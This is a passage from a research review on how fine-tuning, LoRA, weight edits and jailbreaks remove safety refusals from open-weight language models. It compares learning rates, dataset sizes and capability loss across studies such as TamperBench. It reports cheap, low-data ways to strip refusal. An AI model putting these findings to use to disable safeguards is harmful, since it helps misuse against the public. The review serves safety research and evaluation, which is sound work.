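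On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best settings cut unsafe answers from 83 to 24 out of 520 after training on Dolly (15.96 to 4.62 per cent), and from 96 to 42 after training on Alpaca (18.46 to 8.08 per cent). Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following marked out of 10, went from 4.46 to 4.89 on Dolly and from 4.98 to 4.67 on Alpaca. So the gentler runs had learned to follow instructions about as well. On two newer models the reduction was larger, but all three got worse at handling harmless requests. These are the results after training on Dolly:

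| Model | Unsafe answers, default settings | Unsafe answers, best settings | Harmless-request score, default settings | Harmless-request score, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0% | 4.6% | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 88.6 | 80.0 |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 82.9 | 77.6 |

The harmless requests come from a collection designed to resemble attempts to trick a model, so excessive caution probably explains part of the 5 to 9 point loss. TruthfulQA scores rose on all three models, which also makes general damage less likely. The better settings helped much less against real attempts to trick the model. Llama still gave unsafe answers to 48.9 per cent of them, down from 57.5 per cent.

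The improvement came from a search over many runs, and a developer who picks the best run using one list of harmful requests should expect a somewhat worse result on a new list. The choice of data can matter more than the settings. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama on 15,000 or 50,000 examples from Orca, another public instruction dataset, at most one answer in 520 was unsafe.

To avoid the search, they propose keeping a running average of the weights:

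average after step t = η × average after step t − 1 + (1 − η) × weights after step t

With η = 0.25, unsafe answers after training on Dolly fell to 2.7 per cent, and the harmless-request score stayed at 80.0. The proposed explanation is that the average keeps the model close to its original weights. But the formula as printed multiplies the original weights' share of the average by 0.25 at every step, so that share falls to about a millionth after ten steps. Either the software does more than the formula describes, or the benefit has another source.

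Kim and colleagues also trained Llama on the obedience examples from the 2023 study. Its answers were unsafe 45.8 per cent of the time with the default settings and 0 per cent with the best ones. Choosing good settings could help a fine-tuning service that fixes them for its customers, but it doesn't protect an open-weight model, whose users choose their own.

### Returning refusal or a degraded model

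Qi and colleagues attribute the late fall in harmfulness to overfitting. A model that trains for too long on one set of answers fits them so closely that it gets worse at other tasks, including answering harmful requests. On this account, the safety training has not come back. Vishnubhotla and colleagues instead describe the fall as a recovery of the model's safeguards, though they say the mechanism is unclear.

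The paper's own results for Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca support the explanation that training damaged the model. Between the first and fifth epochs, a safety classifier rated the answers as less harmful, while a separate grader found that the model complied with more requests. Since the model had not gone back to refusing, its answers must have become milder or less useful. The two measures followed each other more closely in the larger models.

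The multilingual study contains another case of damage. After one epoch, Qwen3-0.6B carried out fewer harmful requests, but also fewer harmless ones. A return of refusal would not explain the drop on harmless requests. Gemma-3-1B carried out far more harmful requests, with little change on harmless ones. For the zeros at five epochs, Hawkins and colleagues give no scores on harmless requests or general knowledge, so collapse is a reasonable but untested explanation.

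Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that refusal can return with longer training. When they trained Llama on Dolly at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, unsafe answers stayed common however long they trained. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, longer training reduced the share of unsafe answers from 15.6 to 8.6 per cent, with helpfulness about the same or better. They counted an answer as safe only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, mostly apologies and refusals. Gibberish would normally have counted as unsafe, so damage to the model alone should have raised the share. However, the list includes words such as "illegal", so a harmful answer containing one of them could have counted as safe.

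The grades from 2023 are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Between one epoch and five, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of answers with the top grade fell by 8.8 percentage points, and its average grade fell by 0.44. If those 8.8% of answers had all dropped from 5 to 1, the average would have fallen by only 0.35, so other answers must have received lower grades too. In the version of the scale that Kim and colleagues print, a 1 means the answer declines the request. A model that still tried to comply but did it badly would more likely have received 3s and 4s, though an answer that missed the point entirely might also get a 1.

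Both things probably happen. Damage is the better explanation for the smallest models and for long training on little data, and returning refusal is plausible for larger models under gentler settings. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues added random noise to Llama's weights and found that refusal disappeared at a level where helpfulness was declining only slowly. A single training run that pushes a model steadily away from its original weights might therefore remove its refusal first, making it more harmful, and its competence later, making it less harmful.

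Four measurements on the same checkpoints would help to separate the explanations:

| Measurement | If refusal has returned | If the model has degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the model clearly declines | More | No more, or fewer |
| Plainly harmless requests that it answers properly | About the same | Fewer |
| General benchmarks unrelated to the training data | About the same | Lower |
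| Coherence of its answers to harmful requests | Normal | Poor |

None of these studies reports all four after every epoch, and accuracy on the training task can't replace them. After training on ARC, some models scored higher on ARC but answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automated judge rated many of these answers unsafe.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend assessing coherence by reporting perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. They ran the fine-tuned model's answers through GPT-2, an older model, and treated high perplexity as a sign of incoherence. Hawkins and colleagues instead measured how well each fine-tuned model predicted Wikipedia text. They found no damage in English by this measure, even for Qwen3-0.6B, so a model can become worse at answering questions and still predict ordinary prose well.

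### Choosing a learning rate and a stopping point

For a developer with ordinary data, the best-supported advice is to start with a low learning rate and raise it only if the model fails to learn the task. The effect on accuracy is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that the lower rate usually gave worse task accuracy, but they trained for one epoch at both rates, so the low-rate runs may have needed more training. Kim and colleagues trained for longer at lower rates and kept most of the helpfulness. A low rate with several epochs therefore looks better than a high rate with one, although it takes more computing time and may make the model somewhat too cautious.

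Stopping training as early as possible does not reliably preserve safety. In the runs by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, models were generally least safe in the first two epochs, before they reached their best accuracy. On GSM8K and the science questions, where models learn to write out full answers, the most accurate LoRA checkpoints had gained 15 to 54 points in accuracy. Their rates of harmful answers ranged from 19 points below the original model's to 2 points above. Llama-3.1-8B went from 45.9 to 68.5 per cent on GSM8K, while its harmful answers rose from 5.1 to 6.9 per cent. For tasks like these, a developer can reasonably choose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out questions and then test it for safety. Very small datasets and tasks with one-word answers need more care, because some models trained on them have stopped answering sensibly.

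Developers have to run the safety test on the exact model they plan to release. In one run by Fraser and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B carried out 73 per cent of harmful requests after four epochs on Dolly. In another run with the same settings, it carried out 82 per cent. The runs differed only in their random seeds and in chance variation in the model's answers. A nine-point gap between two learning rates, each tested in a single run, could therefore be due to chance.

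Mixing in examples of refusal can also help. When Zhang and colleagues added one randomly chosen safety example from a public collection for every hundred task examples, Llama's average rate of unsafe answers fell from 20.2 to 7.5 per cent. Choosing examples that addressed the model's own weak points lowered it to 4.3 per cent. Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about two points. Random examples from a second, noisier collection raised the rate to 59.2 per cent, so developers also have to check the safety data. They still have to choose the learning rate carefully. *AsFT* (2025), which proposes a different defence, tested two methods that rely on added safety data and found that both worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, outside which harmful answers increased rapidly.

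## Comparisons of low-rank adaptation with full fine-tuning

LoRA restricts how a model's weights can change, so it might preserve more refusal or general ability than full fine-tuning. LoRA can remove refusal about as thoroughly as full fine-tuning when the training examples are harmful, but it seems to remove less when they are ordinary. It also tends to preserve more general ability over long training runs, although the evidence comes from datasets far larger than the ones that remove refusal.

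### LoRA on its own

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) gave an early demonstration in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They used only one GPU and spent less than $200 on data and rented hardware. The fine-tuned model refused 5 of 520 harmful requests on one test, or about 1 per cent. On a second test, which they built themselves, it refused 5 of 783 requests, while the original model refused 744.

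Lermen and colleagues found no drop in general ability on either benchmark they ran. MMLU rose from 0.62 to 0.63, and HellaSwag, which tests whether the model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, rose from 0.82 to 0.83. They did not try full fine-tuning, and they withheld their dataset and exact method to make copying harder. Their result shows that LoRA was enough to remove refusal from a large model, but not how much data or training it took or whether full fine-tuning would have reduced general ability.

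In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to train Llama-3 8B Instruct on 243 harmful examples for four epochs. The model's refusal rate fell from 95 per cent to zero, and a safety classifier rated 92 per cent of its answers unsafe.

They also measured the model's loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where lower is better. The table gives the loss on web text from the Pile dataset, on answers the original model wrote, and on answers from the Alpaca dataset. The last row gives results for a method that involves no training and edits the weights so that the model can no longer represent one direction in its internal activity on which refusal depends.

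| Llama-3 8B Instruct | Refusal rate | Loss on web text | Loss on its own earlier answers | Loss on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 2.348 | 0.195 | 1.912 |
| After LoRA | 0% | 2.382 | 0.273 | 1.626 |
| After direct edit | 1% | 2.362 | 0.213 | 1.944 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so LoRA raised it by about 3.5 per cent on web text (e^0.034 ≈ 1.035) and by about 8 per cent on the model's own answers (e^0.078 ≈ 1.081). Some of the second increase is probably due to a change of style, because a model that has learned to answer differently will give its old answers a lower probability. Style may also explain the improvement on Alpaca, since Arditi and colleagues suggest that the answers in their training data resembled Alpaca's. These figures suggest that capability fell only slightly, but they can't be converted into benchmark points, so they don't show whether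 the model would stay within a 1 or 2 per cent limit on capability loss.

The direct edit removed nearly all refusal by changing each matrix it touched by a matrix of rank one, the lowest rank a change can have. LoRA's limit on rank therefore can't be relied on to protect a model's safety training.

### What counts as the same dose

A fair comparison of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with full fine-tuning uses the same examples and number of steps for both, but tunes the learning rate separately for each method. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested a range of learning rates in every condition, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. On ordinary instruction data, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

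With each method at its best learning rate, LoRA learned small and medium-sized datasets as quickly and as well as full fine-tuning. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than the added matrices could store, and in some experiments when the batches were large. A hundred examples hold far less information than that limit. Under the usual scaling, which divides BA by r, the learning curves for different ranks were nearly identical early in training and separated only later, so using a low rank does not reduce the effect of a short run.

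These experiments measured how well the model learned its new task, not how much it forgot or whether it still refused harmful requests, but they do show how a safety comparison could go wrong. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, people who switch to LoRA often mistakenly keep their old learning rate. A researcher who did this would undertrain the LoRA model and might then conclude that LoRA protects refusal. Reusing a learning rate at a different LoRA rank may also cause problems. Thinking Machines found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, but *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) starts from the observation that the best rate changes whenever the rank changes.

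How well LoRA learns also depends on which matrices it adapts. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned substantially less well when it adapted only the attention matrices. Attention-only LoRA with 0.25 billion trainable weights did worse than feed-forward-only LoRA with 0.24 billion, so the number of trainable weights does not explain the difference.

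### Refusal after harmful and ordinary training

LoRA and full fine-tuning removed refusal almost equally well in the TamperBench experiments. Hossain and colleagues report an average StrongREJECT score across 21 models of 0.82 for harmful full fine-tuning and 0.81 for harmful LoRA. Each score in these averages comes from the most harmful run in a separate search over training settings, excluding runs that lost more than a tenth of the original MMLU-Pro score. The averages therefore show how harmful each method can make a model, but not how much training that takes.

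Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with ordinary data in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They used LoRA to train seven chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, from five model families, on five benign datasets. Three contain general instructions or coding requests (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), and two contain narrow tasks (GSM8K and the medical exam questions of MedQA). Using three random seeds for each combination produced 105 models, and they added 15 more from a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token.

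For two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, they also ran full fine-tuning on the three instruction datasets, again with three seeds, which produced another 18 models. Every run took 200 steps with a batch size of 8, covering 1,600 examples. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, the tenfold ratio that Thinking Machines recommends.

An AI judge then decided whether each model complied with each of 288 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama complied with 0.7 per cent of them and Qwen with 3.1 per cent. The table gives compliance rates averaged over the three seeds.

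| Model | Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 46.9% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 45.2% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code-Alpaca | 38.9% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 25.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Dolly | 28.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Code-Alpaca | 28.4% | 62.1% |

Full fine-tuning produced more harmful compliance than low-rank adaptation in all 18 pairs of runs that shared a model, dataset and seed. The average gap was 32 percentage points for Llama and 25 for Qwen. Harmful compliance varied a lot between seeds (for example, from 53.5 to 84.4 per cent for Llama after full fine-tuning on Dolly), but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap in the same direction in every pair.

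The gap may come from the choice of matrices rather than the low rank. Cao and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, the setup that learned poorly in the Thinking Machines experiments, while full fine-tuning could change all the weights. The LoRA models may therefore have learned less from their training data, but Cao and colleagues do not report how well each model learned it. They also cite research that traces the production of refusals to the feed-forward matrices, which their LoRA runs left frozen. If that research is right, LoRA on all the matrices could weaken refusal considerably more than these results suggest.

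Stopping training too early is a less likely explanation. Cao and colleagues tested one seed of each LoRA run at intermediate points. Among the runs that ended with clearly weaker refusal, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50, 20 after 100 and 22 after 200. The falling learning rate would itself flatten the curve, but going from 50 to 200 steps added only four points. A somewhat longer run at these settings would probably not have closed a gap of 25 points or more.

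The two studies can both be right because they compare the methods under different conditions. If LoRA can remove as much refusal as full fine-tuning but needs more training to do so, a search for the most harmful run would produce nearly equal scores, while a test at a fixed number of steps could show a large difference. The type of data probably matters too. Even a restricted update like LoRA's can make a model comply when every example trains it to, but the incidental damage from ordinary examples may depend on how much else in the model changes. In Llama, full fine-tuning shifted the model's internal representation of the test requests nearly twice as far as LoRA did.

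Cao and colleagues did not run any general benchmarks, so it is unclear whether full fine-tuning also reduced capability more than LoRA did. The fully fine-tuned models wrote less fluent answers, which is the only hint that it did. Two AI judges agreed on 93.3 per cent of these answers, compared with 98.7 per cent for the main set of LoRA models. Garbled answers do not explain the higher compliance, because the judges had a separate label for incoherent text.

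They also did not test full fine-tuning on narrow tasks. After LoRA training on GSM8K or MedQA, Llama complied with at most 1.4 per cent of harmful requests and Qwen with at most 3.8 per cent. A developer who plans to fully fine-tune a model on arithmetic or medical questions can't assume that it would still refuse harmful requests as reliably.

### Forgetting over long training runs

Biderman and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of capability loss, training Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics with both methods. They measured forgetting by the average score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science). A higher score means the model forgot less.

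| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction tuning | 0.509 (rank 64) | 0.414 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 0.567 (rank 256) | 0.559 |
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.617 (rank 256) | 0.545 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.616 (rank 256) | 0.613 |

LoRA clearly preserved more than full fine-tuning did after training on code. Guessing would score about 0.33 on these tests. After instruction tuning on code, the fully fine-tuned model scored only 0.08 above that, compared with 0.18 for the LoRA model. The two methods hardly differed after training on mathematics. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics written in English is closer than code to what the model learned in pretraining, so it requires less change.

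Forgetting generally increased with longer training and, for LoRA, with higher rank. Higher ranks also learned more, so LoRA at low ranks forgets less partly because it learns less. On a test of writing short Python programs, LoRA at rank 64 scored 0.417 after four epochs, compared with a best score of 0.497 for full fine-tuning. At rank 256, LoRA reached 0.498 and still forgot less than full fine-tuning. In mathematics, the trade-off between learning and forgetting slightly favoured full fine-tuning, which reached a GSM8K score of 0.641 after two epochs, while LoRA at rank 256 peaked at 0.634 after eight.

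One possible reason for the difference is that full fine-tuning changes the weights in more complicated ways. Biderman and colleagues found that its weight changes had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than a typical LoRA setup allows, and that this rank increased during training. But LoRA can also cause forgetting in a different way. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, called intruder dimensions, which full fine-tuning does not. Most of LoRA's forgetting came from these directions. When the researchers scaled them down after training, the model got better at predicting text like its pretraining data and lost little performance on the new task.

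Ordinary LoRA also causes more forgetting than necessary. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and measured forgetting with the same three tests. They compared ordinary LoRA with a version that estimates which of the added weights matter most to older abilities and penalises changes to them. The new version scored 64.9 per cent on the three tests, against 60.9 per cent for ordinary LoRA, with about the same accuracy in arithmetic (24.0 against 24.8 per cent). A cruder penalty on all changes raised the test score slightly further, to 65.7 per cent, but reduced arithmetic accuracy to 18.4 per cent.

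### From a hundred thousand examples to a hundred

Very little of this applies to the small datasets that remove refusal. The code dataset that Biderman and colleagues used for instruction tuning has about 110,000 examples, 1,100 times as many as a set of one hundred, and they trained on it for up to 16 epochs. Even GSM8K is about 75 times as large as such a set. Low-rank adaptation and full fine-tuning start from the same model, so any difference in forgetting develops during training, and it may still be tiny after a few dozen steps. Removing refusal also probably requires less change to a model than teaching it to program. Biderman and colleagues started from a model without safety training, so their experiments did not test how either method affects refusal.

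In TamperBench, the fully fine-tuned models behind the 0.82 average had lost at most a tenth of their MMLU-Pro scores, so LoRA could have preserved at most about that much more on this test. Without that limit, the most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B saw its score fall from 59 to 18 per cent. Someone who chooses settings without checking capability may therefore lose far more of it than someone who checks.

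### The missing comparison

On ordinary data, LoRA probably removes less refusal than full fine-tuning does with the same number of examples and steps. It doesn't seem to change how much refusal harmful data can eventually remove. For capability, there is good evidence of a difference between the two methods only after long training, and the difference is large for code and negligible for mathematics. A fine-tuning service that offers only LoRA may therefore reduce accidental damage to its customers' models, but it is unlikely to get much protection from customers who upload harmful examples. Evaluators who test only with LoRA could also underestimate how much refusal full fine-tuning on ordinary data removes.

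None of these studies trains the same model on the same small set of harmful examples with both LoRA and full fine-tuning and measures refusal and capability at each dataset size. Such an experiment would need to tune the learning rate separately for each method, apply LoRA to all the weight matrices, and repeat every run with several seeds. Dataset sizes between five and a hundred examples would be the most informative, because refusal falls fastest in that range.

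Researchers could also match the models on refusal, which avoids having to define an equal dose of fine-tuning. They would train with each method until the model refused, say, 20 per cent of harmful requests, and then compare general ability. If the LoRA models scored higher, an attacker could use LoRA to remove safety training with less loss of ability, even if it took more steps. The benchmarks would have to be large, since the differences may be only a point or two.

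## Tests that cap the permitted loss of capability

The main TamperBench results count only fine-tuned models that kept at least 90 per cent of their original MMLU-Pro score. Within that limit, some amounts of fine-tuning can remove most refusal from chat models of up to 8 billion parameters. It is less certain that any amount can do so with a capability loss of only 1 or 2 per cent, because most published tests are too small to measure such losses.

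### How the search works

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Some are base models, which have been through pretraining but not safety training. Others are chat models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had modified to resist tampering. They tampered with each model in nine ways. Six of the methods fine-tune the model on harmful examples, two fine-tune it on harmless text, and one interferes with the model while it runs, without changing its weights.

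For each combination of 21 models and eight fine-tuning methods, a search program trained 40 copies, using earlier results to choose the settings for later ones. This produced 6,720 fine-tuned models. The runs used sets of 1,350 examples and lasted up to 1,024 steps. Hossain and colleagues measured each copy's harmfulness and its score on MMLU-Pro. They discarded every copy whose score had fallen by more than 10 per cent and reported the most harmful one left.

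The search optimized only for harmfulness, and the limit on capability loss was applied afterwards. A search that also optimized for capability might have found copies that were just as harmful but had lost less capability. In that respect, the results probably understate what a careful attacker could do.

The measure of harmfulness is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed because many earlier measures gave full credit to any answer that was not a refusal. It uses 313 harmful requests. An AI grader marks each answer as a refusal (1) or not (0) and rates its specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

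score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. An answer rated 5 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (1 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.875.

### Results with and without the limit

Under the 10 per cent limit, each model's most harmful copy scored above 0.74. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added tamper resistance, the highest scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

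These scores combine willingness to answer with answer quality, but the separate ratings show how often the model still refused. Averaged over the harmful kinds of tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10 per cent of the requests, and its answers were rated 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Putting those figures into the formula gives 0.9 × (0.955 + 0.938) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.85, which matches Hossain and colleagues' reported average. So this model can lose about nine in ten of its refusals while its MMLU-Pro score stays within 10 per cent of the original.

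The finding that every model scored above 0.74 after tampering somewhat overstates how much safety training was removed. The base models had none to remove, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which rose to 0.90, had already scored 0.64 before any tampering because it refused so little. The smallest models ended up with lower scores because they gave worse answers. Qwen3-0.6B-Base refused about as often as Qwen3-8B-Base after harmful tampering (12 per cent against 10).

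Hossain and colleagues also repeated the selection with a limit of 20 per cent. A looser limit lets in more copies, so the highest score can rise but cannot fall. It had little room to rise because the unmodified 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were already within 0.14 of the maximum. The differences between model families persisted. For example, the chat versions of Qwen3 were still less harmful than the base versions.

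Capability fell much further without the limit. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro dropped from 59 to 18 per cent. Guessing scores about 10 per cent, so the model lost 41 of the 49 points it had above chance.

StrongREJECT did not detect the collapse, even though Souly and colleagues designed it to measure whether an answer is useful. Its grader judges whether an answer is specific and convincing, and a badly damaged model can still write confident, detailed answers that are wrong, so researchers also need a separate capability test.

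### What a 10 per cent loss amounts to

The table shows how many points a model can lose under the 10 per cent limit at two starting scores, and how many it could lose under stricter limits. It also gives each loss as a number of questions out of the 560 that Hossain and colleagues used.

| Original MMLU-Pro score | 10% limit | 2% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4.5 points (25 questions) | 0.9 points (5 questions) | 0.45 points (2 or 3 questions) |
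| 59% | 5.9 points (33 questions) | 1.2 points (7 questions) | 0.6 points (3 questions) |

A model that starts at 45 per cent is allowed to fall to 40.5. Measured from the chance level of 10 per cent, that is a loss of 4.5 points out of 35, or about 13 per cent of what the model could do beyond guessing. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, reports a gap of 9 points between GPT-4 Turbo and its successor GPT-4o. The permitted loss is therefore modest but not negligible, at about half the difference between two generations of a leading model in 2024.

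 The limit is only a ceiling, though, and a copy that passed may have lost much less.

A modest loss of capability matters more when the misuse involves many steps. Someone who wants a single question answered would barely notice it, but errors accumulate over a long task. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes ten steps without a mistake in about 60 per cent of attempts (0.95¹⁰). At 90 per cent per step, that falls to about 35 per cent. MMLU-Pro consists of separate questions, so it can't show whether tampering makes a model worse at long tasks in this way.

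### What 560 questions can detect

The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For a score of 45 per cent on 560 questions, that is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 560), or about 2.1 points. The difference between two independent scores like this has a standard error of about 3.0 points, so the 4.5-point limit is only one and a half standard errors. A copy that had really lost 6 points would pass about three times in ten because of chance in which questions were sampled. An earlier version of the experiments used 140 questions, which doubles these standard errors.

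This calculation somewhat overstates the error, because the original and fine-tuned models answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes the error that comes from some questions being harder than others. If a tenth of the answers change between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.0 to about 1.3 points. Averaging over repeated answers reduces it further, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this can let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

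560 questions are therefore enough to check a 10 per cent limit, but not a 1 per cent limit. The full MMLU-Pro test has 12,032 questions, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026). Even with the full test, if a tenth of the answers changed, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, while a 1 per cent limit permits a loss of only 0.45 points.

The other weakness is that a single test, MMLU-Pro, stands in for every skill. Large losses on MMLU-Pro coincided with large losses on four other tests in 79 to 89 per cent of cases, or 22 to 25 out of only 28. That supports using MMLU-Pro to detect a badly damaged model. But a cap on capability loss depends on other skills being preserved whenever the MMLU-Pro score is, and the agreement figure doesn't cover those cases.

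Hossain and colleagues compared changes in MMLU-Pro scores with changes in five other capability tests across 48 combinations of model and tampering. The rank correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.69, where 1 means that two measures put the cases in exactly the same order and 0 means no relation. A tampered model can therefore stay within the permitted loss on MMLU-Pro and still lose much of another ability, such as writing code.

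### Fewer examples and larger models

The main TamperBench runs used 1,350 examples, far more than the 10 to 100 that remove refusal in other experiments. They show that refusal can be removed with a modest loss of capability, but not that a small dataset is enough. Hossain and colleagues separately trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 64 or 3,000 harmful examples, with 70 trials for each. The best runs scored around 0.63 for harmfulness with 64 examples and around 0.7 with 3,000, a small increase for 47 times as much data. MMLU-Pro scores fell by a similar amount in both cases. Both harmfulness scores are lower than in the main results, possibly because they come from a second version of the grader, which also gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a lower average (0.76 instead of 0.85).

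The paper also reports training two larger models on 64 harmful examples, with 30 trials each. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The paper gives no MMLU-Pro scores for these runs and doesn't state whether the 10 per cent limit applied. The runs are therefore good evidence that larger models lose their refusal just as easily, but they don't show how much capability the models lost. The paper's conclusion that tampering preserves capability "regardless of family, scale, or defense" reads as if they did.

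Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, covered a wider range of sizes by fine-tuning five Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, on 51 harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, most of the models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of requests about biological weapons. Afterwards, compliance reached as much as 95 per cent. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge hardly changed, ranging from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to about 85 per cent for the largest both before and after fine-tuning.

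The same fine-tuned models did much worse when they had to write their answers out. On 100 harmless trivia questions, an AI judge typically rated their answers 10 to 30 percentage points below those of the original models, with smaller losses in the larger models. A fall of that size would break a 10 per cent limit. The two results are compatible because the multiple-choice score came from the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D. That method detects whether the model still has the knowledge, but it can fail to show that the model has become worse at using it.

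This is the best evidence that the loss of capability isn't negligible, but removing refusal may not have caused it. Fine-tuning on harmless examples lowered the quality of the answers by a similar amount, and quality stayed about the same when Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusal by editing the weights directly. A more likely cause is brief training on a small dataset, which can change how a model writes regardless of what the examples contain. Dombrowski and colleagues also didn't set a limit on the loss, so other settings might have caused less.

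The evidence is thinner for the largest open-weight models. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* studied a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, which quotes the evaluation, an expert cut refusals on standard tests from 100 to 5 per cent in about ten hours, using less than $500 of computing. The evaluators wrote that the model "appears to have retained nearly all of its capabilities", but "nearly all" is too vague to check. If they are right, safety training can be removed at low cost, with little loss of capability, from models more than a hundred times larger than those in the main TamperBench runs.

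Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they report that it still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. Their results show how much ability an attacker might reach, not how much ability a model loses along with refusal. But an attacker can also train a model in the skill they care about, which might make up for damage to its other abilities.

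### The accuracy lost when refusal is removed

Nobody can easily check whether a model's instructions for a weapon are correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless subjects that have known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to decline questions about biology or mathematics, removed that refusal in various ways, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

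tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) ÷ original accuracy

The accuracy after the attack counts only questions that the model actually answered, so leftover refusals do not inflate the tax.

Some prompt-only attacks sharply reduced accuracy, in mathematics by up to 92 per cent of its original level. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 per cent of the GSM8K problems, so a drop that large would leave it solving about 8 per cent. Fine-tuning, which Nikolić and colleagues tried on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, largely preserved accuracy. One plausible reason is that many prompt attacks disguise or reword the question, which makes it harder to answer, while a fine-tuned model receives the question unchanged.

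The test favored fine-tuning. The models trained on correct answers in the subject they had learned to refuse, which could have improved their accuracy as well as removing the refusal. The refusal was also artificial and recent, so it may have been easier to remove without other damage than a developer's own safety training. The result shows that fine-tuning can remove refusal without reducing accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much capability a model loses when fine-tuning on harmful examples removes real safeguards.

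Even prompt attacks may reduce capability less as models get stronger. Nikolić and colleagues found about the same loss in a 405-billion-parameter model as in smaller ones, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found an average loss of 33.1 per cent in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 per cent in the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

### How low the cost can go

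The evidence that safety training can be removed with a capability loss below 10 per cent comes partly from small experiments. Yang and colleagues, for example, measured an average loss of 1.3 per cent after training on 100 harmful examples. Direct edits to the weights provide further evidence. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters before and after an edit that suppresses refusal. Five of the scores changed by less than a point. The sixth, for Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7 to 72.6, a loss of 2.8 per cent, which could be chance on a test of 1,000 questions.

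Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it could in principle arrive at the same weights as such an edit and remove refusal with little loss of capability. Training on harmful examples may not find those weights, because the examples also teach the model a style and a set of habits. The loss of answer quality that Dombrowski and colleagues measured suggests that these side effects can be substantial.

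Harmfulness and capability loss are also only loosely connected. In TamperBench, the rank correlation between the change in harmfulness and the change in MMLU-Pro score was −0.39. More harmful copies tended to have lost more capability, but there were many exceptions, and an attacker needs only one. It seems likely that safety training can be removed with a loss of around 2 per cent on knowledge tests, but doubtful that the loss in the quality of written answers can be kept that small. Existing measurements can't show whether a 1 per cent limit is achievable.

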